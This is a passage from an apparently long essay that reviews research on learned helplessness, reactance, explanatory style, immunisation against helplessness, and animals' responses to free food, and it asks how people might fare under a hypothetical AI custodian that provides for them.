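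Later studies of real bans avoid some of this difficulty by comparing people just before and just after a ban begins. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that when Laurin surveyed people in San Francisco about a ban on selling plastic water bottles, those who answered just after it began were more positive about it than those who answered just before. The Association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* reports that Laurin also surveyed 248 Canadian smokers around the time Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and again concluded that people rationalised the ban once it was in force.

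The San Francisco ban was already settled the day before it began, so the original explanation, certainty, cannot account for the change on its own. Laurin thinks people rationalise a restriction once it feels like a real part of their present lives.

The largest body of evidence comes from Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*. They used survey data from 49,674 people and ran six preregistered experiments with 4,629 more. People felt more reactance to policies such as car bans and vaccine mandates while governments were planning them than once they were in force. People think more about their personal losses before a policy starts and more about the gains to society afterwards. Reminding them of those gains before a policy started reduced their reactance.

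There is now good support for the finding that resentment fades once a restriction is in place. This differs from the 2012 finding that certainty makes people like a restriction more than if they had never heard of it, because people can resent a policy less without coming to approve of it. The British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get easier ride once passed* adds that the research did not account for trust in government. People might be slower to forgive a government they distrusted. The policies also had benefits for society that people could think about instead of their losses.

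### Does acceptance fit the model?

Laurin's explanation for why people accept restrictions fits Wortman and Brehm's account. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, she says that if nothing can be done about a restriction, "I'm better off if I just give up". Like the tenant in the last column of the table, someone who learns that a law is certain doesn't expect to control it, so Wortman and Brehm would predict that they give up without fighting first.

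But the model predicts that such a person will become passive, and doesn't explain why they would start to like the law. Laurin's students hadn't failed at anything, and their opinions shifted after they read a few sentences. Mikulincer's students, by contrast, felt incompetent after repeated failure. A helpless person still wants the outcome but thinks they can't get it, while someone who has rationalised its loss wants it less.

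Acceptance is therefore better seen as an addition to the model than as its last stage. Wortman and Brehm described how hard people try, while Laurin and colleagues measured how much people care. Both can change in the same person, who might fight for a freedom, give up, and only then decide that it was never worth having. To tell acceptance from helplessness, an experimenter could give the freedom back and make sure people knew it. Those who had only given up should start using it again, but those who had stopped caring might not.

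Acceptance may also end abruptly. Laurin and colleagues, writing during the uprisings that began in the Middle East in 2010 and 2011, suggested that citizens rationalise what a regime does as long as it seems permanent. When they see similar regimes fall, they may become angry about restrictions they had tolerated for years. This was speculation, but it follows from their second experiment, in which a small chance of escaping the ban was enough to make people resent it.

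## Does it matter whether everyone is powerless or only oneself?

People who watch a similar regime fall may become angry partly because they see that others in their position could do something. Such comparisons also matter to someone who has given up. A student who can't solve a problem may decide that nobody could, or that everyone could except him. His efforts make no difference in either case (ΔP is zero), so the original theory of learned helplessness did not distinguish the two.

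In *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) thought this was one reason the theory had failed for people. It couldn't predict who would lose self-esteem, how long helplessness would last or how far it would spread. One accountant who loses his job may stop looking for work and leave his tax return undone but remain a good father and enjoy parties, while another may also neglect his children and avoid his friends. Some people recover within minutes and others take years.

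Some laboratory results were puzzling too. After succeeding or failing at a task, helpless students changed their predictions for the next try less than other students did, as if they thought the task depended on luck. But on questionnaires they said it depended on skill, just as the others did. Their answers make sense if they thought other people had the skill and they didn't.

### Asking why

Abramson and colleagues proposed that people who find they are helpless ask themselves why, and that their answer affects what they expect in future, and so how helpless they become.

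The cause a person gives for being powerless can vary in three ways. It is internal if it puts the person at a disadvantage compared with similar people, and external if those people would have done no better. It is stable if it will last and unstable if it will pass. It is global if it affects many parts of life and specific if it affects only a few. A researcher whose paper a journal rejects might think "I am stupid", which is internal, stable and global. If she thinks instead that the editor is stupid, the cause is external and specific, and she can avoid it by sending her next paper to a different editor.

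The main example in the 1978 paper is a student who thinks he has just done badly in the maths part of an American graduate entrance exam. He will take the verbal part within the hour and can retake the maths some months later. In the table, "no" means only that the theory doesn't predict the problem.

| His explanation | Type of cause | Helpless in the verbal test | Helpless at the maths retake | Lower self-esteem |
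|---|---|---|---|---|
| I lack intelligence | internal, stable, global | yes | yes | yes |
| I'm exhausted | internal, unstable, global | yes | no | yes |
| I lack mathematical ability | internal, stable, specific | no | yes | yes |
| I'm fed up with maths problems | internal, unstable, specific | no | no | yes |
| The company sets unfair tests | external, stable, global | yes | yes | no |
| It's Friday the 13th | external, unstable, global | yes | no | no |
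| The company sets unfair maths tests | external, stable, specific | no | yes | no |
| The maths test was number 13 | external, unstable, specific | no | no | no |

It is hard to believe that a student who thinks he was merely exhausted will lose self-esteem. The theory's authors later dropped that prediction.

The three dimensions also explain why students recover when experimenters admit afterwards that nobody could have solved the problems. The students no longer have reason to blame themselves, so their self-esteem should recover. They also learn that the cause was specific to the laboratory, so they have no reason to expect failure elsewhere.

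### Personal and universal helplessness

In another of the paper's examples, a father does everything he can to save a child with leukaemia, which the example treats as incurable. Nothing helps, so he concludes that nobody could save the child, and gives up. This is universal helplessness, the belief that neither oneself nor anyone else could control the outcome.

The paper contrasts him with a student who studies endlessly, takes remedial courses and hires tutors, but still fails. The student concludes that he is stupid and gives up. This is personal helplessness, the belief that others could control the outcome but you cannot.

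The theory predicts that only the student will lose self-esteem:

1. People become passive when they expect that nothing they do will affect the outcome. The father and the student both expect this, so both become passive.
2. People become sad when they expect something very bad to happen, or expect to lose something they badly want. The father and the student both do, so both become sad.
3. People judge their own worth largely by comparing themselves with others like them.
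4. The student thinks his classmates could pass. The father doesn't think other parents could cure leukaemia.
5. So the student thinks less of himself, and the father does not.

The same reasoning applies to two people who expect never to find work. The one who blames a national economic crisis should be sad and as passive as the one who blames his own incompetence, but shouldn't feel worthless.

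The second step needs a qualification, as Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale admitted. They would each have liked a million dollars from the journal's editor, thought it very unlikely and could do nothing about it, yet they weren't depressed. They suggested that people grieve only over outcomes already on their minds, but they left the problem unsolved.

The result also depends on whom people compare themselves with. A child doesn't lose self-esteem by failing at problems that only professional mathematicians can solve. By the same reasoning, people who were equally powerless under an AI custodian might become passive without thinking less of themselves, unless they came to see it as a peer.

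This makes some cases hard to classify. Abramson and colleagues suggest that therapists tell a woman who can't get a job that the system limits women's opportunities and that she isn't incompetent. They call this explanation external, but by their own definition it is external only if she compares herself with other women. If she compares herself with the men who got the jobs, the cause counts as internal, although it gives her no reason to think less of herself. Personal helplessness therefore shouldn't always lower self-esteem. It may matter more whether people think their disadvantage reflects badly on them.

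### Does self-esteem fall as predicted?

Abramson tested the prediction in 1977 and got the expected result. Personal and universal helplessness both impaired performance, but only personal helplessness lowered self-esteem.

A later experiment did not find this. In *The effects of the performance and gender of relevant peers*, students without control compared their performance with that of a peer who was working for the experimenter. The comparison was meant to make some students feel personally helpless and others universally helpless. The personally helpless students were more depressed in mood than the universally helpless ones, and only they were more depressed than the comparison group. Their self-esteem, however, was no lower than that of the universally helpless students.

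The students also tended not to blame themselves or lasting causes. If they didn't believe they were to blame, the experiment hardly tested what happens to people who do. But it does suggest that people can fail where a peer succeeds and still protect their self-esteem. It can't show whether both kinds of helplessness make people passive, because the helpless students did not perform worse in the way the theory predicts.

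Another experiment from the 1970s supports the finding on mood. Abramson and colleagues report that Wortman and others led some students to believe they were personally helpless and others to believe they were universally helpless. The first group was more distressed. Neither group did worse on a later task. Students who had lacked control without being given an explanation didn't either, so the task may not have been sensitive enough to detect helplessness.

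The evidence that both kinds of helplessness impair performance is mixed. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976), students tried unsolvable problems and then anagrams. Students who weren't depressed did badly on the anagrams whether they blamed themselves or the problems, as the theory predicts. But depressed students did much better when they blamed the difficulty of the problems, so for them, at least, blame affected performance as well as self-esteem.

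In an experiment by Tennen and Eller, students failed at problems labelled as getting either easier or harder. Those given the "easier" problems later did worse on anagrams, while those given the "harder" ones did better than they otherwise would have. But students who fail at easy problems may conclude both that they are at fault and that they'll fail at other things, so the experiment doesn't show which conclusion made them do worse.

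Teasdale found that students who had failed blamed themselves less if they then succeeded at something, and that recalling past successes reduced self-blame just as much. But only real success improved their performance. So it may be possible to reduce people's self-blame without making them any less passive.

So there is some evidence that failing alone feels worse than failing with everyone else, but the evidence that failing alone lowers self-esteem in particular is thin. All these experiments also used minor tasks that students could forget by the next day, unlike a lasting loss of power over their lives.

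### From helplessness to hopelessness

In 1989 Abramson, Metalsky and Alloy revised the theory again. *Cognitive Vulnerability-Stress Models of Depression in a Self-Regulatory and Psychobiological Context* (Abramson, Alloy and colleagues, 2002) explains the new version, called hopelessness theory. People are hopeless if they expect something very bad to happen, or something they badly want not to happen, and believe they can't change this. According to the theory, hopelessness is enough to cause one type of depression, though other types may have other causes.

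Three kinds of conclusion can make people hopeless after a bad event:

- The event was important and had a lasting cause that affects many parts of life.
- The event will lead to other bad things.
- The event shows that they are worthless or deficient.

A student who fails a test might think she lacks intelligence, will never get into medical school and is worthless. She is much more likely to become depressed than a student who thinks he didn't study enough and that the result will push him to do better next time.

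Like sadness in the 1978 theory, hopelessness doesn't require self-blame. The father in the leukaemia example could be hopeless without thinking that he had failed. But self-esteem is now expected to fall only when people blame a cause that is internal, stable and global, so a student who blames exhaustion for his bad result should keep his self-esteem. Being powerless together with everyone else may therefore protect people's self-esteem, but it doesn't protect them from hopelessness if they all expect something terrible.

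The new theory also takes account of how important an event is. Looking back in 2000, Maier and colleagues pointed out that people can't control traffic lights or pollen counts, but probably nobody becomes depressed about them.

### Explanatory style and depression

People who habitually blame bad events on stable, global causes have what psychologists call a pessimistic explanatory style, or attributional style. Hopelessness theory predicts that this style makes people more likely to become depressed when something bad happens, but not otherwise.

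The Cognitive Vulnerability to Depression Project, a study at two American universities, tested whether a pessimistic style comes before depression. Researchers selected first-year students who weren't depressed and assessed them every six weeks for two and a half years. Among students who had never been depressed, those with a pessimistic style were more likely to develop major depression.

This is better evidence than a single survey, which can't show whether pessimism leads to depression or depression makes people pessimistic. But the researchers compared only students from the top and bottom quarters, which makes differences easier to find. The students also had to score high or low on a measure of rigid beliefs, such as the belief that one must succeed at everything to be happy, so the comparison can't show how much explanatory style matters by itself.

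*Relation Between Attributional Style and Subsequent Depressive Symptoms* (Huang, 2015) combined 52 studies that followed a total of 12,594 people over time. A pessimistic attributional style correlated moderately with later depressive symptoms, but the correlation shrank considerably once Huang took account of how depressed people already were. Among people with equal symptoms at the start, those whose style was one standard deviation more pessimistic later had symptoms only 0.10 standard deviations worse. This could understate the effect, because their style may already have contributed to the earlier symptoms.

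Valentine, Pössel and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between attributional style and symptoms of depression in youth*, combined 153 studies of attributional style and depression. They found a link large enough to be meaningful, and thought most studies had probably underestimated it because their questionnaires were unreliable. The studies measured style and depression at the same time, so they can't show which came first.

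People with serious real problems are a harder test for the theory. In *A Longitudinal Examination of the Hopelessness Theory of Depression*, Kneebone, Guerrier and colleagues (2015) surveyed people with multiple sclerosis three times, a year apart, and got more than 380 replies each time. A pessimistic style predicted later depression, but not after the researchers adjusted for depression at the start. The theory's central prediction is that this style does more harm to people who have more bad events in their lives, and the researchers found no substantial evidence of that.

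The severity of the events may matter. In their 2002 chapter, Abramson and colleagues discuss a study of adolescents in which explanatory style made the most difference when stress was low and little when it was high. Severe enough events might depress almost anyone, however they explained them. This is only a possibility, because the study's measures of both style and stress had weaknesses.

Explanatory style seems to have a usually small effect on later depression. *The Hopelessness Theory of Depression* (2015), a review of 25 years of research, found consistent support for several main parts of the theory. Most of that evidence is about how individuals explain bad events in their own lives, and much less of it is about whether people feel better when everyone is powerless.

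### Do people ask why at all?

Wortman and Dintzer objected in 1978 that people may not usually look for causes when they lose control. *Conditions affecting the occurrence of causal attributions* also points to the lack of experimental evidence that they do. A questionnaire can hide this, because students asked to rate possible causes of their failure will answer even if they had never wondered why they failed.

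Weiner (1979), whose work on how people explain success and failure had influenced the reformulation, agreed that it was unclear when people ask why something happened. But he cited evidence that they ask more often after failure or rejection than after success or acceptance. This evidence partly answers the objection, since the theory is mainly about bad events. It also suggests that people whose lives are going well may seldom wonder why they have no control.

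Defenders of the theory can also reply that expecting to have no control makes people passive. Someone could form that expectation from repeated failure without ever asking why they failed. But if people often do so, the theory loses much of its advantage over the original, because it uses people's explanations for failure to predict how long helplessness will last and whether self-esteem will fall.

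Even when people do ask why, the three dimensions leave out whether they could change the cause. In experiments by Carol Dweck and others, girls of about ten who failed tended to blame a lack of ability and did badly on the next test. Boys tended to blame a lack of effort or bad behaviour, and did well. Both groups blamed themselves, but the boys blamed things they could change. Abramson and colleagues recognised that whether a cause can be changed might need to be a fourth dimension.

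The distinction between personal and universal helplessness may also work differently in collectivist cultures. Maier and colleagues noted that the line between internal and external causes is hard to apply in these cultures, where people attach less importance to the difference between themselves and others. The student who fails while his classmates pass might not feel that the failure was his alone.

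## Does earlier experience of control protect people who lose it later?

How people explain a loss of control probably depends on what they were used to. Someone whose actions have usually worked might treat the loss as an exception and keep trying. But they might also take it harder than someone who never had control. Experiments on dogs and male rats mostly support the first prediction. There is much less evidence from people, and some of it supports the second.

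### Dogs that had escaped before

*Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967) tested whether dogs that had first controlled shock would resist helplessness. Seligman and Maier gave nine dogs ten trials of escapable shock in a shuttle box. The next day they strapped the dogs into a harness and gave them 64 five-second shocks that the dogs could not stop. A day later the dogs went back to the shuttle box. The table compares them with three other groups of nine.

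| First, in the shuttle box | Then, in the harness | Final test in the shuttle box |
|---|---|---|
| Escapable shock | Inescapable shock | Escaped normally |
| Nothing | Inescapable shock | Often failed to escape |
| Escapable shock | No shock | Escaped normally |
| Inescapable shock | Inescapable shock | Often failed to escape |

Seligman and Maier called this protection immunisation. The last group, which they added after the main experiment, shows that earlier shock protected dogs only if they had been able to escape it.

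Pressing the panels beside the dog's head in the harness did nothing, but dogs that had escaped shock the day before pressed them more than dogs that had never been in the shuttle box. Their earlier control made them more persistent.

Maier and Seligman acknowledged in 1976 that the dogs in this experiment might only have practised jumping, because the first task was also the final test. They also described an unpublished experiment by Maier and Rhoades that avoided this problem by using three different tasks. Rats first learned to end shocks by turning a wheel, then received inescapable shocks in a tube, and finally had to escape shock by running across a shuttle box and back. Although turning a wheel gave them no practice at running, the rats that had controlled the first shocks escaped better than those that had not, but the protection was only partial.

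### How far the protection reaches

In rats, control over one kind of harm can protect against another. Baratta and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats controlled a series of shocks and a week later suffered social defeat, meaning that another rat dominated them. Defeat normally leaves rats bad at escaping shock, but it did not in these rats. The shocks and the defeat happened on different floors with different experimenters, so the rats had little reason to connect the two.

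Protection can also last into adulthood. In *Short- and long-term consequences of stressor controllability in adolescent rats* (2012), 35-day-old rats received shocks that they either could or could not control. Baratta and colleagues report that the rats received inescapable shocks 56 days later, as adults, and that those that had controlled the earlier shocks did not show the usual effects.

A newer experiment gives a less impressive result. In *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns* (2026), Levy, Frank and colleagues measured the stress hormone corticosterone in rats that received inescapable shocks a week after their first session. The figures are averages for groups of eight male rats.

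| First session | Corticosterone after the second session (micrograms per decilitre) |
|---|---|
| Shock with control | 30.7 |
| Shock without control | 39.9 |
| No shock | 28.3 |

The rats that had lacked control reacted more strongly the second time, while those that had had control reacted about as strongly as rats that had never been shocked. So control kept the first session from strengthening the later reaction, but it gave the rats no advantage over those never shocked. Immunisation requires such an advantage, which the dogs had when they returned to the shuttle box.

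Earlier control does not immunise female rats, but Levy and colleagues found that having control lowered their corticosterone during the first session from 64 to 49 micrograms per decilitre. A week later, the three groups of females did not differ reliably. A smaller hormone response therefore does not guarantee that an animal will cope better with later shocks.

### How control might leave a lasting mark

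Baratta and colleagues attribute immunisation to a lasting change in the pathway through which the prefrontal cortex inhibits the brainstem. Inescapable shock does not normally activate this pathway, but it does in male rats that controlled a series of shocks a week earlier. When experimenters silenced the prefrontal cortex during either the earlier shocks or the later ones, the rats were not protected.

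The change seems to require new proteins. When experimenters stopped the prefrontal cortex from making them, a working wheel still protected rats from the immediate effects of the shocks, but not from the effects of later shocks.

The lasting change also depends on a stressor occurring while the prefrontal cortex is active. Experimenters used a drug to activate the prefrontal cortex in rats. The drug gave no protection to rats that received no shocks, but it immunised rats that received inescapable shocks at the same time.

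Baratta and colleagues infer that someone who experiences only positive events may be impossible to immunise. If so, people who had chosen their own meals and hobbies all their lives would be no better prepared for a disaster than people who had chosen nothing.

Two older findings count against this. In *Immunization and helplessness phenomena in the rat in a nonaversive situation* (1977), which used no shocks or other aversive stimulation, rats that had faced an insoluble problem later did badly on a visual task, but less badly if they had solved a soluble one beforehand. Maier and Seligman describe monkeys that Jules Masserman frightened while they were feeding. Most stayed disturbed almost indefinitely, but those that had learned to work the feeder themselves gradually began to try its switches again, and grew bolder as food reappeared.

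Neither finding is decisive. An insoluble problem may be frustrating enough to count as a stressor, and Masserman did not set out to vary control. There may also be two kinds of protection. Solving problems might teach an animal that effort works, which would help it with later problems, while only control over something unpleasant would change how its brainstem responds to shock.

### Does constant success protect people?

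Seligman proposed in 1975 that a history of control would immunise people too against helplessness, because they would come to expect control. Frost writes in *Immunization Against Human Helplessness* that later experiments challenged this. People whose actions had brought a reward every time became helpless when they lost control. Those who resisted helplessness had earlier received some rewards that depended on what they did and some that did not.

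Frost's dissertation compares this with the well-known finding that animals rewarded only some of the time keep trying for longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time.

People who are used to complete control may be the quickest to notice that they have lost it. Suppose one student has always solved her problems and another has solved half of his, and both then get problems that nobody can solve. She can tell from her first failure that something has changed. He would fail four times in a row about one time in 16 (0.5⁴) even if nothing had changed, so he has good reason to keep trying.

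This may not contradict the animal experiments, because the rats had only limited control and could end each shock but not prevent it. People whose efforts have often failed, but have worked often enough to be worth making, may be in a similar position. How much success people need for protection remains unclear, because comparing a mixed record with a perfect one doesn't show the minimum.

Training in coping may also protect people. In *The effects of cognitive coping strategies on learned helplessness*, another dissertation, some people learned ways of coping before they lost control over a task. On later anagrams they did about as well as people who had kept control, and their mood was similar. People who had received only attention from the experimenter became helpless. A shorter version of the training did not prevent problems with mood and motivation, so preparation evidently takes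 some effort. The flattering feedback that Meier and colleagues gave their volunteers in 2025 did not even raise their confidence.

The review *Leveraging the science of stress to promote resilience* concludes that studies of rodents and adult humans suggest that controllable stress may protect against later stress. It also proposes, as a hypothesis for future research, that adolescents might benefit more than children or adults because the brain circuits involved are at a sensitive stage. Applying results from an hour of puzzles to a lifetime of running one's own affairs would be a large extrapolation.

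### Do people who are used to control suffer more?

Wortman and Brehm's model implies the opposite prediction: people who expect control will be more distressed when they lose it, because only those people fight to get it back.

The most striking support comes from a 1969 experiment on rhesus monkeys by Charles Stroebel, which Maier and Seligman recount. The monkeys learned to press a lever that cooled their overheated chamber and controlled loud noise, annoying light and mild shocks. Stroebel then pulled the lever back so that the monkeys could see it but not press it. He also stopped the heat, noise, light and shocks, so the monkeys no longer needed the lever.

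At first the monkeys responded frantically. Then their brain temperature became irregular and their daily rhythms broke down. They grew weak and listless, and their fur became matted. Two spent hours catching insects that weren't there, and three pulled out their hair compulsively.

These monkeys had lost control without losing anything they had used it to get. If people reacted the same way, a custodian could not prevent the harm just by removing every danger. But the experiment doesn't show that losing control is worse than never having it, because Maier and Seligman mention no comparison with monkeys that had never had a working lever. The monkeys had also been through heat, noise and shocks, and seeing the lever out of reach may itself have distressed them.

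Old people in institutions are a closer comparison, because many of them ran their own homes for decades before somebody else took over. Janoff-Bulman and Marshall studied such a population in *Mortality, Well-Being and Control* (1982), but their study doesn't firmly support either prediction. The World Database of Happiness excludes it because it used no valid measure of happiness. Deaths are easier to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody can randomly assign people a lifetime of control or none. Residents who had more control in the past may also have been richer, healthier or younger than the rest.

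The two predictions concern different things, which makes them easier to reconcile. Experiments on immunisation mostly measure whether an animal still tries to escape, and they end with a test in which escape is possible again. Control seems to encourage effort in general. Costanza-Chavez (2025), in *Controllable stress facilitates increased effort in social and nonsocial tasks*, reports that rats that had control over shocks later worked harder, both in contests with other rats and on tasks they did alone.

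Effort is useful if control comes back. Seligman and Maier's dogs pressed useless panels, but the next day they were in a box they could jump out of. If they had stayed in the harness for months, their persistence might only have prolonged their frustration. An animal can be immune to helplessness and still be miserable, and it would count as protected in these experiments.

### People who have never had control

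Dogs raised in laboratory cages have had little chance to control anything. Maier and Seligman report that two sessions of inescapable shock were enough to make such dogs lastingly helpless. Dogs with an ordinary past soon recovered from one session, but after four sessions they were still helpless a week later.

This fits the idea that everyday control protects against later helplessness. But a caged dog also lacks company, exercise and variety, and lacking any of these might make it more vulnerable.

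Lacking control early in life is not always harmful in itself. In another experiment that Maier and Seligman describe, young rats received escapable shocks, inescapable shocks or no shocks soon after weaning. At 90 days old, the rats that had received inescapable shocks failed to learn to press a lever three times to end a shock, while those that had received no shocks learned as well as those that had been able to escape. *Controllability affects endocrine response of adolescent male rats to stress* also reports that uncontrollable shocks in adolescence left rats more impulsive and less flexible as adults, while controllable shocks had only very mild effects.

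People who had lived comfortably without control since birth would resemble the unshocked rats more than the helpless ones. They would lack the protection that comes from having coped with something unpleasant, so they might give up quickly if the custodian stopped providing for them. But they would also not be disappointed by a lack of control, because they would never have expected to have it. The first generation under a custodian would be more inclined to persist, but they would also have more reason to miss the control they once had.

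An animal without this protection can still recover from helplessness. Seligman and others took three dogs that had become chronically helpless, removed the barrier from the shuttle box and dragged them across on leashes, and each crossing ended the shock. The dogs began to cross by themselves after 20, 35 and 50 pulls, and they kept escaping when the experimenters put the barrier back. Their recovery was complete and lasting, but it depended on someone giving them an action that ended the shock.

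## Do good things that come regardless of effort do harm?

Almost all the animals and students in these experiments lost control over something unpleasant. People under a custodian would mostly lack control over good things, such as meals and medical care that came whatever they did. Psychologists call these noncontingent rewards. They might make people slower to learn when effort starts to matter again, more fearful, or less happy, and the evidence differs for each effect.

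### What the theories predict

The original theory of learned helplessness applied to good outcomes as well as bad ones. A pigeon that gets grain every minute whatever it does has no more control than a dog that gets shocks it can't stop. By Maier and Seligman's reasoning, the pigeon should also try less and be slow to notice if its actions began to produce food.

The prediction about learning matters more than the one about effort, because a well-fed pigeon that stops working is behaving sensibly. It is helpless only if it still doesn't work, or learns unusually slowly to do so, once work is the only way to get food.

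The revised theory gives no reason to expect harm from good things that come regardless of effort. Baratta and colleagues treat passivity as an unlearned response to prolonged aversive events, and free grain isn't aversive. Free grain could still do harm, though, because a pigeon might learn to wait for food, and the habit could be hard to break.

### Lazy pigeons

Engberg and colleagues tested the prediction on pigeons in 1972 and called their result "learned laziness". In Maier and Seligman's account, one group of pigeons learned to press a treadle, or pedal, to get food. A second group got food whatever it did, and a third had only a little practice at eating from the feeder. All the birds then went through a procedure called autoshaping, in which a disc on the wall lights up now and then and food follows, whether or not the bird pecks the disc. Pigeons normally start pecking it anyway.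 The birds that had worked the treadle were the quickest to start, and the birds that had received free food were the slowest.

Maier and Seligman describe two objections that Gamzu, Williams and Schwartz raised in *Pitfalls Of Organismic Concepts* (1973). One was that birds in autoshaping get food whether or not they peck. Their pecking is largely an automatic reaction to a light that signals food, so a bird that starts late isn't necessarily unwilling to work.

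The other objection concerned habits. The treadle birds had learned to press a treadle, and the free-food birds had probably learned to stand by the feeder. Either habit would interfere with pecking a key. The experimenters removed the treadle before the test but left the feeder in place, so only the free-food birds still had the cue for their old habit.

Welker, who had worked on the first experiment, answered both objections by swapping the tasks.

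| | Engberg and colleagues | Welker |
|---|---|---|
| How the working group first earned food | Pressing a treadle | Pecking a key |
| Test for all groups | Pecking a key, which earned nothing | Pressing a treadle, which earned food |
| Equipment from the working group's training | Removed before the test | Left in place |
| Slowest to learn | Free-food group | Free-food group |

The effect was larger when Welker required three presses for each delivery of food. This is the best evidence for learned laziness, because the birds now had to do something to be fed. But they may have been slow to find the treadle because they had learned to wait by the feeder, even if they had learned nothing general about whether effort works.

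Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck (1974), in *Effects Of Treadle Training On Autoshaped Keypecking*, found more support for the habit explanation. Earlier training made very little difference to how quickly pigeons learned to peck, but it did affect how much they pecked once they had learned. Birds that had received free food pecked less than untrained birds, which looks like laziness. But birds that had worked for their food also pecked less if the treadle was still there, and working is very unlikely to have taught them to be lazy.

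Schwartz and colleagues also tried a version in which a peck cancelled the food, so a bird did best by not pecking the key. The birds that had earlier worked the treadle pecked far more than the others, so if the training had made them industrious, it also made them lose food. The researchers concluded that earlier habits competed with pecking, and that there was no need to suppose the birds had become either lazy or industrious.

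A small part of the effect may be more general. Wasserman (1975), in *Explicitly unpaired key light and food presentations*, gave pigeons a lit key and food at separate times before autoshaping began. The birds later took longer to start pecking, and pecked less once they had started. The delay occurred only when the light was the same as before, so they had probably learned that this light did not go with food. They pecked less even when the light was different, which is harder to explain by something they had learned about one signal.

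In 2000, Maier and colleagues listed uncontrollable good events among the early questions about helplessness and called the phenomenon "quite robust and general". But in 1976 Maier and Seligman had warned that many of the experiments were open to other interpretations, and that seems a better description of the pigeon studies. Free food can probably make a pigeon slower to learn a new way of getting fed. That is much milder than what happened to the shocked dogs, most of which never learned to jump the barrier.

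### Students who are always right

Maier and Seligman also counted unsolvable problems as uncontrollable rewards, since every answer has the same chance of being called correct. They cite an experiment by Bainbridge in which young rats tried to learn whether black or white led to a reward, but some were given a version with no solution. Twenty days later, those rats did very badly on solvable problems, including a maze. Unsolvable problems had a similar effect on the students Hiroto and Seligman tested.

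These experiments don't isolate the effect of good outcomes, because subjects given an unsolvable problem also keep failing. Maier and Seligman say that rats find it unpleasant to run to where they expect food and find none. If the rats and students became helpless, repeated disappointment could be the reason.

Benson and Kennelly tested the effects of uncontrollable success and uncontrollable failure separately in an experiment published in 1976. They told some students that every answer was correct, whatever it was, and gave others unsolvable problems. Only the students with unsolvable problems did badly afterwards. This null result for uncontrollable success fits the revised theory better than the original one.

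The result may not apply to people who know their rewards are unearned, though. A student who hears "correct" every time has no reason to suspect that his answers make no difference, unless he gives one he knows is wrong. So the result may show only that people do well after a run of successes they believe they earned.

Pigeons often seem to notice when food no longer depends on their pecking. The review *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* reports that several experimenters trained pigeons to peck for food and then delivered it whether or not the birds pecked. In many cases the pigeons almost stopped pecking. If they had judged only by how often food followed a peck, they should have continued, because it still often did. In a better experiment on people, researchers would tell participants plainly that they would be paid whatever they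 did, and then measure how quickly they learned a task on which their pay depended.

Constant success might also leave people unprepared for failure, as in the experiments Frost described. The people in those experiments had earned their rewards, but someone who received everything without effort would also lack practice at failing.

### Working for food that is free

Animals often work for food while identical free food lies beside them, which researchers call contrafreeloading. This is evidence against the idea that free food makes animals idle, because idle animals would ignore any chance to work while the free food lasted. Some studies test whether animals will work for any food before the free food runs out, and others test whether they prefer the food they have to work for.

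In *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024) reviewed the earlier studies and ran their own test on pet dogs. The table lists some of the studies.

| Animal | Willing to work while free food remained | Preferred to work |
|---|---|---|
| Starlings, crows, grey parrots | Yes | Yes |
| Chimpanzees, maned wolves | Yes | Not assessed |
| Rats | Yes | Yes in five studies, no in two |
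| Pigs | Yes | Yes in one study, no in another |
| Dogs | Yes | No |
| Cats | In one study of two | No |

The 38 dogs ate at home from a tray and from a snuffle mat, a fabric mat with the same amount of food hidden in it. Over ten meals they were willing to search the mat but did not prefer it. Cats are the clearest exception. Six laboratory cats in an early study finished all the free food before working for any. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, wondered whether this was because those cats had been kept hungry, so they tested 17 normally fed cats in their own homes. None ate more from a food puzzle than from a tray, and eight ate less than a tenth of the food in the puzzle. This is odd because cats are hunters and will even interrupt a meal to go after more prey.

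People do this too. Delgado and colleagues mention a study in which younger adults preferred pressing a lever for sweets or money more strongly than older adults did.

Contrafreeloading is compatible with the finding that pigeons stopped pecking when food came anyway. An animal working beside a full tray still gets food by working, whereas the pigeons' pecks had stopped producing anything. Animals seem willing to do unnecessary work, provided it has some effect.

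That doesn't prove they want control for its own sake. Some rats have preferred pressing a lever to receiving free food at the same rate, which suggests that they do, but they might be learning where to find food in case the free supply runs out. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* cites evidence that gerbils preferred harder-to-reach food only when the food was hidden, and took the easy food when they could see all of it. Boredom may matter as well, since animals kept with little to see or hear work more for food they could have had free. Animals work less for such food when they are hungry or when the work is harder.

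The habit also seems weaker in some animals that humans have long fed. White Leghorn hens, bred to lay eggs, do less of it than their ancestor, the red jungle fowl. Rothkoff and colleagues suggest that house cats may do little of it because they don't search for food in their daily lives, though this wouldn't explain why some domestic pigs and rats preferred to work for food.

Contrafreeloading is evidence of what animals choose when they have both free food and food they must work for. An animal can enjoy working without being harmed by a free meal. But contrafreeloading does suggest that a provider who left nothing useful to do would take away something many animals would have chosen.

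### Growing up with control over food and treats

Free rewards might affect an animal's temperament without affecting how fast it learns. Experimenters have tested this by raising young animals that control their food or treats, along with yoked partners that get the same rewards whatever they do.

The results for rats are mixed. For the master's thesis *Emotionality and Intelligence in the Hooded Rat*, Vasiljkovich (1971) put 24 newly weaned males into cages with two levers. In half the cages, one lever delivered a food pellet and the other a little water. In the other half, the yoked cages, the levers did nothing. After 20, 30, 40 or 50 days, she placed each rat in a bright, open arena for four minutes a day and recorded how much it moved about and defecated, among other signs of fear.

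The rats with control were less fearful than the rats without it after 20 and 50 days. After 30 days there was no difference, and after 40 the rats with control were more fearful. Vasiljkovich thought that unfamiliar cages and building noise might have spoiled the results at 30 and 40 days. But each group had only three rats at each length of time, so chance could easily have produced the whole pattern. Control made no difference to how well the rats solved problems.

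Joffe and colleagues reported a clearer effect in 1973. Rats that had grown up controlling their food, water and lighting were less fearful in an open arena than rats that had received the same things without controlling them.

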